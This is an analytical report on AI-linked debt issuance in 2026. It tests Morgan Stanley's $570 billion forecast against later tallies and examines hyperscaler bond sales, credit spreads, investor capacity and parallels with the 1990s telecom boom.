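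The straight-line projection is also less reliable than its result suggests, because multiplying five months of borrowing by 12/5 turns each extra $1 billion into $2.4 billion. If Amazon had delayed its March sale until June, the count at the end of May would have been $182 billion and the projection $437 billion, almost $130 billion lower, even though Amazon would have borrowed the same amount that year. Amazon's Canadian sale probably missed the cutoff by days, and including it would have raised the projection by $24 billion.

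Extending the January to May pace through December also assumes that Amazon will sell another $75 billion of bonds and Alphabet another $73 billion. They might, but a company that has just raised $54 billion may have enough for a while, and several companies could wait at the same time. Early and late sales would mostly cancel out across thousands of small borrowers, but not when four companies supply two thirds of the total.

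Another way to project the year's issuance is to count reporting seasons. January to May had two, around the start of February and the end of April. June to December also has only two, despite being two months longer. If hyperscalers sold another $156 billion after their July and October results, and everyone else kept to their average so far of $16 billion a month, the year's total would be about $504 billion. That is close to the podcast's "about $500 billion", but there is no evidence that the strategists reasoned this way. Companies also don't always follow the reporting calendar. Amazon, for example, sold debt in March.

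### The 2025 total

Comparing 2026 with 2025 requires a full-year total for 2025, but the bank's growth rate can be used to calculate only the January to May 2025 figure, about $52 billion. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), a short item published on a Chinese financial news site in late November 2026, gives a full-year 2025 figure of $226 billion.

The item doesn't identify who compiled the $226 billion figure or the 2026 tally beside it. The item came from another Chinese site, 观点网, which says only that it gathered the data from public information. EconoTimes had published the same 2026 tally a day earlier and called it "a market estimate". So the $226 billion can't be attributed to Morgan Stanley.

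The $226 billion tally could be the baseline for Morgan Stanley's forecast, because $570 billion is about 2.5 times as much, which fits the bank's "more than double". But according to the item, the tally includes private debt, most of which Morgan Stanley seems to leave out.

Without the $226 billion figure, the 2025 total is known only roughly. It was below $285 billion and probably above $190 billion, since people rarely describe a tripling as "more than double".

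Other totals for 2025 vary widely with the definition used. Dealogic counted about $108 billion of bonds from the five biggest borrowers, according to Duprey. Reuters' *AI spending spree drives global tech debt issuance to record high* (2025) reported that Dealogic also counted $428.3 billion from technology companies of every kind worldwide by the first week of December. Morgan Stanley's narrower figure of $165 billion for the large cloud companies lies between the two. Neither Dealogic total covers the same debt as the $570 billion forecast, so comparing them with the forecast gives unreliable estimates of growth, more than fivefold from the smaller total and a third from the larger.

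Bank of America's figure is probably consistent with Dealogic's. Edwards (2025), in *Big 5 AI ‘hyperscalers’ have quadrupled their use of debt*, cites a November 17, 2025, note in which the bank put the same five companies' borrowing at $121 billion for the year so far. That included $27 billion for Meta's Louisiana data center, which has its own financing. Edwards mentions a $15 billion debt sale by Amazon on November 17 as if the $121 billion excluded it. Subtracting the data center's $27 billion and adding Amazon's sale gives $109 billion, almost exactly Dealogic's total.

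### If 2026 had followed the pattern of 2025

If AI-linked debt issuance in 2025 totaled $226 billion, only 23% of it came in the first five months. At the same share, issuance in 2026 would total about $1.03 trillion, and borrowers would have to sell about $114 billion a month from June to December, equivalent to two deals the size of Amazon's record one every month. If the 2025 total was instead $190 billion or $285 billion, the 2026 total would be $870 billion or $1.3 trillion. All three estimates are far above Morgan Stanley's forecast.

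But borrowing rose late in 2025 because the boom began then, and there is little reason to expect a similar jump every autumn. *Top US tech firms raise record $120-bn debt to fund AI infra* (Acharya, 2025) summarizes a Reuters count of the large bond sales between September and late November: $30 billion at Meta, $25 billion at Alphabet, $18 billion at Oracle and $15 billion at Amazon. These sales total $88 billion, about four fifths of what Dealogic counted for the five companies in 2025. Oracle's sale was on September 24 and Meta's on October 30. Before September, the group had sold no more than about $20 billion.

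Most of the 357% growth came from the five companies, which had barely started borrowing for AI in early 2025. Based on Dealogic's and Morgan Stanley's figures, their issuance rose from at most $20 billion in January to May 2025 to $159 billion a year later, at least an eightfold increase. All other borrowers' issuance rose from at least $32 billion to about $77 billion, at most a 2.4-fold increase. The five companies' growth in the second half of 2026 could not start from such a low base.

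Borrowing from January to May 2026 was about $184 billion higher than in the same months of 2025, an average increase of about $37 billion a month. A more moderate projection assumes that this dollar increase, rather than the percentage increase, continues for the rest of the year. It gives a 2026 total of about $670 billion.

All the projections below start from Morgan Stanley's $236 billion figure, and the last two also use the $226 billion for 2025. Morgan Stanley did not make any of these projections itself.

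| Assumption for June to December 2026 | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers sell no more bonds; other borrowers keep the same pace | About $350 billion |
| Hyperscalers repeat their $156 billion after two sets of results; other borrowers keep the same pace | About $504 billion |
| All borrowing keeps the same pace | $566–570 billion |
| Each month brings $37 billion more than a year earlier | About $670 billion |
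| Each month brings 357% more than a year earlier | About $1.03 trillion |

The forecast is in the middle of this range, but it still implied a sharp slowdown in yearly growth. If the $226 billion figure is right, borrowers sold about $174 billion of debt in the last seven months of 2025, or $25 billion a month, compared with about $10 billion a month before that. Selling $334 billion over the same months of 2026 would be an increase of 92%, down from 357%. The growth rate would fall by about three quarters even if monthly borrowing held steady, because the comparison would now include the sales by Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon that started the boom.

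## Issuance from June to early December 2026, and how the forecast did

By the last weekend of November 2026, a tally in the financial press put the year's AI-linked debt issuance at $599 billion. That was 5% above Morgan Stanley's forecast, with almost five weeks of the year left. Borrowing had been uneven, with a record June, a long pause in early autumn and a rush of debt sales by hyperscalers from October 29.

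### The main sales after May

| Date in 2026 | Borrower | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Around early June | Amazon | C$14 billion (about $10 billion) |
| June | Nvidia | $25 billion |
| June | SpaceX | $25 billion |
| June | Company financing chips for Anthropic | $35 billion, privately |
| June or July (inferred) | Amazon | $25 billion |
| August 6 | Alphabet | $25 billion (inferred) |
| October 29 | Microsoft | $25 billion |
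| By November 5 | Oracle, Meta and Alphabet | $25 billion and €15 billion between them |
| November 19 | Alphabet | C$6 billion (about $4 billion) |

June was the busiest month of the year, at $115 billion according to 金融界. The four deals that certainly date from June or the days around it total about $95 billion, of which hyperscalers sold only $10 billion.

Two entries in the table are partly inferred. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*, lists Amazon and Alphabet among the companies that sold $25 billion of bonds in a single offering in 2026, but gives no dates. Neither offering was among those before June. Atkins also counts $182 billion of dollar bonds from the five hyperscalers by the end of October, up from $93.3 billion in all of 2025. They had sold $107 billion by the end of May, which leaves $75 billion from June through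 October for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft.

Amazon's sale probably came before August 3. By that date, Goldman Sachs had counted $194 billion of hyperscaler debt, which equals Dealogic's $159 billion for January to May plus Amazon's Canadian bonds and another $25 billion. 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)时隔9年重返美国投资级债市 拟筹250亿美元加码AI投资* (2026) dates Alphabet's sale to August 6.

After that, large deals stopped. 鉅亨網's *高盛示警：AI債券發行空窗期即將結束！1500億美元融資潮恐衝擊信用債市* (2026) summarizes a mid-October note by Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman Sachs, who found no AI bond deal of $3 billion or more in September or so far in October. There had been 23 such deals since September 2025, together worth $378 billion. If the gap had lasted through October, it would have been the first two consecutive months without one since the building boom began.

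Papai had expected the lull to last longer. In September he predicted only one more hyperscaler bond and a few data center deals in the fourth quarter, according to *高盛警告* (卜, 2026). By mid-October he was warning that the lull could end within two months. Morgan Stanley's own bond desk was more accurate. Matteo Benedetto, who helps run its investment-grade bond sales in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Bloomberg that November is one of the busiest months for companies, and the bank expected heavy borrowing after two volatile months, as 董 reported.

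Microsoft ended the lull on October 29 by selling $25 billion of bonds in ten parts, its first investment-grade bond sale in the United States since 2017. A day earlier, its finance chief, Amy Hood, had told investors that the company would look for outside funding when the terms were attractive, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026).

Oracle, Meta and Alphabet followed within a week. In *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, Moltzen (2026) calculated from regulatory filings that the four companies together raised $50 billion and €15 billion between October 29 and November 5. At the spring exchange rate, that is about $67 billion, more than Amazon's record sale in March. Alphabet borrowed in Canadian dollars again on November 19.

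Amazon opened an $80 billion credit line around the start of November, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). The credit line adds nothing to Amazon's debt until the company borrows from it.

### Where the $599 billion comes from

Neither 金融界 nor EconoTimes says who compiled the tally, so the only way to work out where it came from is to compare it with counts whose compilers are known.

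The tally includes $80 billion for November so far, so it stood at $519 billion at the end of October. It therefore can't be the Federal Reserve's count, which was already above $680 billion, or Bloomberg's, which was at $368 billion on October 29. It is almost certainly not Goldman's either. Goldman's count had reached almost $500 billion by August 3, and later sales by Alphabet and Microsoft alone would have brought it to almost $550 billion by the end of October.

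Morgan Stanley's count fits the tally better. 金融界 reports that only June was busier than November, which had $80 billion of issuance. In Morgan Stanley's count, the busiest month up to May was April, at just over $74 billion, slightly below November's total. The tally's $226 billion for 2025 also agrees with the bank's statement that issuance would more than double.

There are two reasons for doubt. On June 18, Morgan Stanley's strategists put the year's total so far at close to $250 billion, only about $14 billion more than at the end of May. Unless they were using an old number, borrowers would have had to sell roughly $100 billion in the last 12 days of June for the month to reach $115 billion. The $115 billion tally also includes private debt, most of which Morgan Stanley's count seems to leave out. The $35 billion chip financing for Anthropic could therefore make up a good part of June's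 record but be missing from Morgan Stanley's count.

A match is therefore plausible but unproven. If the two series do match, subtraction gives the missing months.

| Period in 2026 | Issuance | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| January to May (Morgan Stanley) | $236 billion | $47 billion |
| June (tally) | $115 billion | $115 billion |
| July to October (by subtraction) | $168 billion | $42 billion |
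| November, to about the 27th (tally) | $80 billion | — |
| Total | $599 billion | |

Issuance differed greatly between summer and autumn, which the $42 billion average does not show. If September and October together brought $50 billion, half of it from Microsoft, then July and August would have averaged $59 billion a month, more than any month before June except April. That is possible, since Alphabet's sale and perhaps Amazon's took place in those months.

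The subtraction also depends on whether both figures count the same private loans. If the tally includes $50 billion of January-to-May loans that Morgan Stanley left out, July to October would total only $118 billion, or less than $30 billion a month.

### The total

According to the tally, borrowing passed $570 billion around mid-November. If December brings another $42 billion or so, the year will end near $640 billion and the forecast will have been about 11% too low. December is often a slow month for bond sales, but private deals could make up for that. In October, Papai counted about $150 billion of chip financing in preparation or already on sale, including a second deal for Anthropic and one for OpenAI, both involving Broadcom. If one of these closes before the new year, it could add tens of billions of dollars to any count that includes private loans.

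An error of 5% to 15% is small for this market, and much smaller than the July 2025 model's error on hyperscaler bonds. The "about $500 billion" that Patkar gave on the podcast in June was less accurate than the written forecast. The tally had passed $500 billion by the end of October and was 20% above that figure a month later.

Slower issuance in the months after June partly offset that month's record total, which helped the forecast's accuracy. If the tally continues Morgan Stanley's series, issuance had reached $351 billion by the end of June, about $68 billion more than the January to May pace would have produced. By the end of October it had reached $519 billion, about $47 billion above that pace.

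### The second-half acceleration

Whether borrowing accelerated depends on whether June is grouped with the months before it or after it. Morgan Stanley made its forecast with data to the end of May. From then until late November, borrowers sold $363 billion of debt, or about $61 billion a month, almost 30% faster than before. By that measure, the bank was right that the pace would pick up.

But the bank predicted a faster second half, and June is in the first half. Issuance was $351 billion from January to June, or $58 billion a month, and $248 billion from July to late November, or about $50 billion a month. For the second half to exceed the first, December issuance would have to be more than $103 billion, a level reached only in June. So the prediction as Reuters worded it will probably prove wrong, even though the bank's $570 billion forecast for the year was too low.

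The acceleration since May also came from different borrowers. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) gives totals for each hyperscaler that add up to $229 billion. Brill, who manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, writes that Microsoft has not borrowed in 2026, so the figures must predate the sales that began on October 29. Adding those sales and Alphabet's Canadian bonds brings the hyperscalers' total to about $300 billion. EconoTimes gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the same five companies, and the two ends look like counts from before and after those sales.

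| Borrowers | January to May, monthly average | June to late November, monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $31 billion | About $24 billion |
| Everyone else | $16 billion | About $37 billion |

Hyperscalers' borrowing slowed by about a fifth, while other borrowers' pace more than doubled. The forecast depended on this growth in the smaller markets. But part of the increase may come from the change of source in June, if the tally includes private loans and Morgan Stanley's count did not.

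### The reason

Morgan Stanley attributed the borrowing to capex, and the hyperscalers' third-quarter results support that. By Moltzen's figures, Amazon took in $42.4 billion from its operations that quarter and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a shortfall of about $35 billion. In their latest quarters, Alphabet's shortfall was $9.1 billion and Oracle's was $5.4 billion. Meta spent more cash than it took in for the first time in more than a decade, according to Azhar.

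Microsoft is the exception because it expects positive free cash flow through June 2027. It borrowed anyway, and Hood cited the need to preserve cash and financial flexibility. That fits the pattern of companies borrowing before they have to.

Capex explains the year's borrowing much better than any particular month's. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, but hyperscalers sold at most about $60 billion of bonds that quarter, and probably less. In June, the record month for issuance, Nvidia and SpaceX together sold more bonds than all the hyperscalers. Nvidia earns its money from other companies' capex, so its borrowing doesn't show that a hyperscaler ran short of cash.

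### The verdict under other definitions

The $570 billion forecast looks too low or too high depending on which debt a compiler counts.

| Count | Latest figure | Compared with $570 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Over $680 billion by October | Passed by October |
| Late-November tally | $599 billion | Passed around mid-November |
| Goldman Sachs | Nearly $500 billion by August 3 | Passed by early November, once later deals are added |
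| Bloomberg | Nearly $368 billion by October 29 | Well short |
| High-grade AI-linked debt worldwide | Over $300 billion by October 26 | Well short |

Alphabet's August sale and the four companies' sales through November 5 total about $92 billion. Adding that to Goldman's August count gives almost $590 billion, without including anything other borrowers raised in those three months.

Adding the same autumn sales and Alphabet's Canadian bonds would bring Bloomberg's count to about $440 billion. To reach $570 billion, other cloud companies and developers would have to issue another $130 billion by the end of December. Morgan Stanley also counted chipmakers, so this comparison is a poor test of its forecast, which was much too high for bonds from cloud companies and developers alone.

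The high-grade figure comes from 第一财经's *美国投资级债券发行规模势创年度纪录* (2026). It is better compared with the bank's older forecast of $400 billion, which seems to have covered only investment-grade debt. With the autumn sales, the figure comes to more than $370 billion, so that forecast may turn out almost exactly right.

Other counts from late summer were also lower than the tally. Prior (2026), in *AI Debt Surge Threatens To Crowd Out Stock Market*, put AI bond issuance at $309 billion on August 21. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated about $320 billion by early September for the five hyperscalers and Nvidia, including separate companies that own data centers and lease them out. EconoTimes gives a range of $570 billion to $680 billion for broad measures, but the lower figure is probably Morgan Stanley's forecast, reported as actual borrowing.

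The claim that issuance would more than double largely holds whichever definition is used. The tally is 2.65 times its 2025 total, and high-grade debt was close to three times its 2025 total by late October. The hyperscalers' dollar bonds started from a higher base, but they had roughly doubled with Microsoft's sale and passed double a few days later.

### Rival forecasts for 2026

Forecasts that covered only hyperscalers were less accurate than Morgan Stanley's broader one. Projections from around the turn of the year put hyperscalers' net issuance at $130–150 billion. Gross issuance reached about twice that, and repayments were too small to explain the difference. Brill puts the growth in hyperscalers' debts since the end of 2024 at $365 billion, which is more than all the bonds they had sold over that period before the October burst.

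Goldman Sachs had much better information, but its forecast was still too low. In its August podcast, *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026), Lynam forecast about $250 billion of debt from hyperscalers for the year, which implied only $56 billion more by the end of December. The companies sold about $106 billion more by November 19, bringing the total to about $300 billion. That would pay for about 37% of the $800 billion of capex that Morgan Stanley expected from the five companies, which is already above the 35% peak that Lynam had forecast for 2027.

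JPMorgan projected $1.5 trillion of AI-linked investment-grade bonds over five years, an average of $300 billion a year. Investment-grade borrowers had passed that average by late October. The five-year projection could still prove right, because borrowing may fall once the companies' cash flow catches up with their spending.

For the whole US investment-grade market, Morgan Stanley's forecast of $2.25 trillion looks better than its rivals'. Sales reached a record $1.76 trillion on October 26, according to 第一财经. At that pace, the year would end at about $2.15 trillion, far above the forecasts of $1.81 trillion from JPMorgan and $1.84 trillion from Bank of America. If anything, this comparison slightly understates Morgan Stanley's accuracy, because this count of sales was lower than the bank's own for 2025. The previous record in this count was $1.75 trillion in 2020, so the 2025 total must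 have been below that, whereas Morgan Stanley's count implies $1.8 trillion.

### Forecasts for 2027

Goldman's research analysts expect hyperscalers to sell $420 billion of debt in 2027, with another $300 billion of project finance, according to 华尔街见闻's *高盛：AI不缺钱，私募市场还有4.5万亿美元弹药*. Goldman's broad count for 2026 had probably reached almost $590 billion by early November, so the $720 billion total implies growth of perhaps a fifth, after a year in which issuance more than doubled. The total may leave out some debt that the broad count includes, such as chipmakers' ordinary bonds.

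Papai's rough estimate is lower, at $340 billion for hyperscalers and chipmakers together. He told clients it was an extrapolation, not an official Goldman forecast. It assumes about $930 billion of hyperscaler capex, with debt paying for 37.5% of it, or roughly $349 billion. At the same share, Morgan Stanley's $1.2 trillion capex forecast would mean $450 billion of debt. Papai also assumed that the dollar's share of hyperscalers' bonds would fall from about 80% to 70%. Judging by Brill's figures and the autumn sales, the share was already about 70% in 2026.

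In a separate estimate, Papai expected $275 billion of AI-linked investment-grade bonds maturing in seven years or less. That would be 20% to 25% of all investment-grade supply in that maturity range, up from about 10% in 2026. Chip financing is a large part of the reason for the increase. The $275 billion overlaps with the $340 billion, so adding them would count some bonds twice.

Free Press Journal's *Investors Urged To Remain Selective In 2027* (2026) reported on December 3 that Goldman's asset management arm expects AI-linked debt issuance to exceed $600 billion. The article links this to a projection of $1.8 trillion in global AI investment but does not clearly give a year for either number. If the debt figure is for 2027, it could mean almost no growth from the late-November tally.

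Morgan Stanley's public comments, such as Tirupattur's in August about a widening financing gap, point toward more borrowing in 2027 but give no figure. Brill gives a sense of the gap's size, expecting hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. Goldman's $420 billion is more than twice that shortfall. The companies could use the rest to pay dividends, repay debt or build up cash for 2028.

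Very little of it would repay old bonds. Moltzen lists about $15 billion of bonds coming due in 2027 at Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet, and Papai puts maturities for hyperscalers and chipmakers at $45 billion over 2027 and 2028 combined. Gross and net issuance for these companies will be nearly the same for at least two more years, so investors will have to find new money for almost every bond the companies sell.

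## How bond buyers responded to the supply

Investors bought a record amount of AI-linked debt in 2026, but they demanded more interest as the year went on. By early August, the credit spread on a group of leading AI borrowers had nearly doubled from its low, even though the largest were among the safest companies in the bond market. Spreads on most other companies' bonds barely changed.

### Why sound companies pay more

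Suppose a bond fund manages $20 billion and can't put more than 2% of it into one company's debt. It can buy at most $400 million of Amazon's bonds, however safe Amazon is. Amazon's next bond has to go to investors who haven't reached their limits. They may be happy with the bonds they already own, so Amazon has to offer a higher yield to persuade them to buy.

If this widens the spread on a new $10 billion bond by 50 basis points, Amazon pays another $50 million a year, or $1.5 billion over 30 years. Owners of its earlier bonds lose money too.

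Those losses are larger on longer bonds. Suppose two bonds pay 5% and trade at face value, and investors start to demand 5.5%. If one matures in five years and the other in 30, the first falls to about 98 cents on the dollar and the second to about 93. The buyer of a 30-year bond also has to judge the company much further into the future. Ablon of Goldman Sachs pointed out in August that Amazon was an online bookshop 30 years ago.

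Many bond buyers also own shares in the companies that are borrowing. A pension fund with $60 billion of shares and $40 billion of bonds might have a quarter of its shares, or $15 billion, in companies that depend on AI. If it also puts a tenth of its bond money, or $4 billion, into AI borrowers, its total exposure rises to $19 billion. The shares and bonds could lose value together if AI disappoints, so the fund may stop buying AI bonds well before it reaches any limit on its bond holdings.

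Buyers can also wait for better prices. In Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*, John Queen, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Capital Group, reasoned that companies expecting AI to return 30% to 50% may not care about an extra 50 or 100 basis points of interest. They will keep selling bonds, so a bond that looks cheap today will probably be cheaper later. Brill was also holding back cash in late November, expecting better prices. When enough investors wait, spreads widen before the new bonds arrive, so expected supply can move prices, as Morgan Stanley said in June.

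### Prices and orders

| Period in 2026 | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months to August 3 | Spread on Goldman Sachs' basket of leading AI borrowers | 74 basis points at its low | Nearly twice that |
| First quarter to late in the second | Insurers ordering at least $50 million of a large deal's 30-year bonds | About 15 | About half as many |
| Up to August 3 | Extra yield on new hyperscaler bonds over existing ones | 2–3 basis points | As much as 20 |
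| Around August 3 | Data center joint-venture deals trading below their issue price | Not given | 17 of 23 |
| October | Highest yield on investment-grade data center bonds | Not given | 7.2% |

The first four rows come from the Goldman Sachs podcast and the last from 董's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

The spread on Goldman's basket was nearly 148 basis points, close to the 165 that Ablon gave for BB bonds, the safest part of the high-yield market. Queen had also seen bonds from companies rated AA or A trade at BBB or BB levels. Part of the reason is that hyperscalers sell many 30-year bonds, and longer bonds usually have wider spreads. Ablon didn't name the companies in the basket, so it may also include weaker ones.

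The wider market was calm. Brill put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s of basis points at the end of November. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve's November report also found little change in investment-grade spreads and only a slight rise in high-yield ones.

The drop in insurers' orders was measured by the number of companies ordering through one bank, so the dollar amount may have fallen by more or less than half. The drop matters because life insurers are natural buyers of 30-year bonds. Long bonds were fairly scarce at the start of 2026, and Ablon remembered clients waiting for them. But by August, AI borrowers had issued 40% of the year's investment-grade bonds maturing in 15 years or more. Investors remained more willing to buy AI borrowers' bonds maturing in ten years or less.

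The new-issue concession is the extra yield a company pays on a new bond over its existing bonds. If Amazon's ten-year bonds yield 5% and it sells a new one at 5.2%, the concession is 20 basis points. On a $25 billion sale, that costs $50 million a year, compared with about $6 million at the concessions normal before investors grew wary. The 20-basis-point figure comes from a single very large deal. It is unclear whether the sales by Oracle, Meta and Alphabet in November needed a larger one.

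Not counting interest, the first buyers of the 17 data center deals had lost money. Rising government bond yields may explain part of the loss, because they can push up the yield on every bond even when credit spreads stay the same. Ablon said high-yield bonds had held up well until about a week before the podcast, when they began to follow investment-grade bonds down.

The 7.2% yield in October was high for investment-grade debt, close to the 7.75% TeraWulf had paid on its junk bonds a year earlier. If a project borrows $10 billion and repays it in equal yearly payments over 20 years, raising the rate from 6% to 7.2% increases each payment from $872 million to about $959 million. The tenant then has to pay more rent, or the owner has to accept less profit.

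October was a bad month for bonds generally. Oil was expensive, investors were selling French government bonds, and some US Treasury yields reached their highest levels since 2002. AI borrowers also had problems of their own. Investors worried about CoreWeave's growing debt sold its bonds, and the selling affected other companies' debt too.

### Too many bonds or more risk

Morgan Stanley's strategists mostly blamed wider spreads on supply. In June, Patkar said the bank was focusing less on hyperscalers' finances, which were very strong, than on the amount of debt they were selling. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, disagreed in September. According to Chief Investment Officer, he argued that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' ability to repay.

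Slok's evidence was the price of credit default swaps, which work like insurance. The buyer pays a regular premium and receives a payout if the company defaults. Premiums had risen for hyperscalers but not for banks, the industry that borrows most. Selling bonds doesn't create swaps, so a glut of bonds alone should affect bond prices more than swap premiums. The cost of insuring Meta's and Oracle's debt also jumped in October, according to 董.

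Investors may buy insurance against a default without expecting one. Someone with too many Meta bonds might find it easier to insure them than to sell them. Ablon said clients were also using the credit market to hedge their bets on AI shares. If many investors do this at once, premiums rise even if nobody has become more worried about the company's finances.

The cost of protection against default kept rising during the autumn lull in large AI bond sales, which gives some support to Slok's view. New bonds can't explain the rise, although the expectation of more bonds could. Companies may also have held back from selling bonds because investors were nervous.

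Both explanations are probably partly right. In August, Tirupattur said unsecured hyperscaler bonds had done worse than securitized data center debt because companies were selling the unsecured bonds much faster and because those bonds exposed investors to a wider range of AI risks. Either reason would make the unsecured bonds do worse, so comparing the two markets can't show which matters more.

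A slowdown in capex would be a better test of whether investors are more worried about the supply of bonds or about what AI will earn. Ablon thought hyperscalers' bonds might rally in a slowdown, even as their suppliers' shares fell, because the hyperscalers would need to borrow less. If the bonds fell instead, AI's earnings would presumably be the bigger worry.

### Room for another $510 billion

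Hyperscalers' share of new US investment-grade bonds rose from 2% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 11% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Vanguard figures in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Goldman's Lynam compared these companies with banks to estimate how much more of this debt the market could absorb.

The three largest borrowers in the US investment-grade market are banks. Each has at most $175 billion of bonds in the main Bloomberg index, and makes up no more than 2.3% of it. Goldman Sachs calculated that if hyperscalers grew to the same size, investors would hold another $510 billion of hyperscalers' dollar bonds.

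Lynam didn't give the full calculation, but it can be reconstructed. Five companies with $175 billion of bonds each would have $875 billion in the index. Subtracting $510 billion leaves $365 billion that they presumably had already. If the bank with $175 billion of bonds is also the one with a 2.3% share, the index totals about $7.6 trillion, and the hyperscalers' share would rise from just under 5% to about 11%.

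That room could last into 2028. Hyperscalers sold about $75 billion of dollar bonds between the podcast and mid-November, which would leave $435 billion. Goldman expects them to sell $420 billion of bonds in all currencies in 2027. If 70% to 80% of that is in dollars, it would use up another $294–336 billion of the room. Lynam was a little more cautious and said there was meaningful room "well into 2027".

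However, one hyperscaler can't use another's room to borrow. A large part of the room probably belongs to Microsoft, which borrowed far less than Amazon in 2026. Amazon needs more money and has less room left. If Microsoft doesn't borrow its share, investors will have to absorb much less than $510 billion before Amazon reaches its limit.

Some of Lynam's clients objected that comparing hyperscalers with banks was too generous. They already owned far more technology shares than bank shares, so they wanted fewer technology bonds. They also pointed out that hyperscalers sell longer bonds than banks do, which carry more risk per dollar.

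If the second objection is right, most of the hyperscalers' room to borrow more could disappear. Suppose a typical bank bond loses 5% of its value when yields rise by one percentage point, and a typical hyperscaler bond loses 10%. Then $87.5 billion of hyperscaler bonds would carry as much interest-rate risk as $175 billion of bank bonds. If each of the five companies had $87.5 billion of debt, their total would be about $438 billion, only about $70 billion more than in August.

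These loss rates are invented, but Ablon gave real evidence of the problem. With bonds weighted by both size and price sensitivity, Amazon had already passed every bank to become the largest borrower in the index, up from 20th a year earlier, and had no room left. Alphabet had risen from 86th to about 18th.

Some high-yield indexes cap each company at 2% or 3%, but the investment-grade index doesn't, so nothing would happen automatically if a hyperscaler outgrew the banks in it. Hyperscalers could pay higher interest on dollar bonds, sell more bonds in other currencies or borrow from private funds, which Goldman Sachs estimated had $4.5 trillion available to invest. That figure covers private equity, real estate and other strategies, so only part of it could become loans for data centers. Lynam thought the companies could reassure bond buyers more cheaply by telling them how much they planned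 to borrow, or by promising not to issue more for a few quarters after a large sale.

### Who stops borrowing when costs rise

Higher spreads normally discourage borrowing, which helps balance supply and demand. In August, Tirupattur argued that they would deter weaker AI borrowers but have almost no effect on the strongest.

Interest is a small part of the strongest companies' costs. Hyperscalers had sold roughly $300 billion of bonds by mid-November 2026. An extra 74 basis points of interest on all of them would cost about $2.2 billion a year, less than 0.3% of the $800 billion Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers to spend on capex in 2026.

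A small developer has much less money to spare. Suppose it builds a data center for $1 billion, borrows $800 million at 7.5%, and collects $90 million a year in rent after running costs. It pays $60 million in interest and keeps $30 million, a 15% return on the $200 million of its own money. If the interest rate is 9% instead, it pays $72 million and its return falls to 9%. The developer might decide that this return doesn't justify the risk of finishing late or losing the tenant. Tirupattur called higher costs "a natural stabilizer of future supply" for borrowers like this.

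If Tirupattur is right, wider spreads won't reduce total AI-linked issuance much, but they will push out smaller borrowers and leave the hyperscalers with a larger share. Many investors already hold too many hyperscaler bonds, so this shift would widen spreads further.

Some weaker borrowers will avoid the higher costs with guarantees from top-rated companies. Tirupattur expected these guarantees to increase as spending shifts from buildings to chips, so that private funds would lend against the equipment. The guarantor takes on some of the risk without selling a bond, so neither its own issuance nor the weaker company's spread shows the full risk.

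Events in the fall fit his view of the strongest borrowers. After spreads widened and the market went quiet, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised about $67 billion in a week. Borrowing costs may have affected the timing, since Microsoft said it would look for attractive terms, but they did not stop the companies from borrowing.

The evidence on weaker companies is less clear. Monthly borrowing by borrowers other than the hyperscalers more than doubled after May, but much of that money went to Nvidia and to chip deals supported by large companies. The increase is therefore weak evidence about developers that borrow on their own, and it doesn't necessarily contradict Tirupattur. CoreWeave's troubles in October are better evidence, and they suggest that investors can quickly make debt expensive for a weak company.

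Brill writes that buyers are also increasingly asking for finished projects, faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral. These terms reduce buyers' losses if a project fails. They may also slow issuance, because some developers would have to finish building before they could sell bonds.

### The comparison with 1997–98

On June 18, Patkar compared the investment-grade market with that of 1997 and 1998. In those years, companies were starting to borrow more to pay for an economic expansion, spreads widened modestly, and corporate bonds could do worse than other risky investments without many companies defaulting. Morgan Stanley expected something similar in 2026. Patkar added that spreads were still low by historical standards.

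The forecast of modest spread widening was good for the investment-grade market as a whole, though perhaps slightly too pessimistic, since the Fed found that spreads had hardly moved by the end of October. It was less accurate for AI companies, as spreads on Goldman's basket nearly doubled.

Comparing 2026 to 1997 or 1998 is less comforting than it sounds, because an investor who buys a 30-year bond would still have to get through whatever follows. In the fall of 1998, Russia's default and the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management pushed spreads up sharply, even though neither had much to do with American companies' investments. The telecom defaults came a few years later.

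### The telecom boom

In its November report, the Federal Reserve said data center investment might soon outpace the telecom boom of the 1990s, according to 樊's summary. It also noted an important difference: hyperscalers' strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow, at least until 2026. That difference was therefore already shrinking at the time of the report.

PIMCO explains what went wrong for the telecom companies. They were right that internet traffic would grow, but it took much longer than they had predicted to fill their new fiber-optic networks. Each company also kept building because it feared falling behind. Equipment makers lent their customers money to buy more equipment, which made demand look stronger than it was and left the lenders exposed to losses when those customers failed.

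Parts of this borrowing look similar to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Chipmakers now guarantee the resale value of their chips so that smaller companies can borrow to buy them, and both chipmakers and hyperscalers own stakes in some of those customers. By PIMCO's measure, hyperscalers' capex is set to grow faster relative to their assets than telecom companies' capex did then.

Telecom companies spent a larger share of their operating cash flow on capex, and their share of the bond market grew more than hyperscalers' has so far. PIMCO concludes that the AI boom is more disciplined and much easier to finance than the telecom boom was. PIMCO manages bonds for clients, so it has an interest in the market staying healthy, but its comparison is fairly balanced.

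Timing matters more to bondholders than to shareholders. Shareholders may be willing to wait ten years for demand to catch up because their gains could be enormous, but bondholders get only interest and principal. If a data center developer has to refinance in five years and demand takes eight to arrive, its bondholders could lose money even though the technology succeeded.

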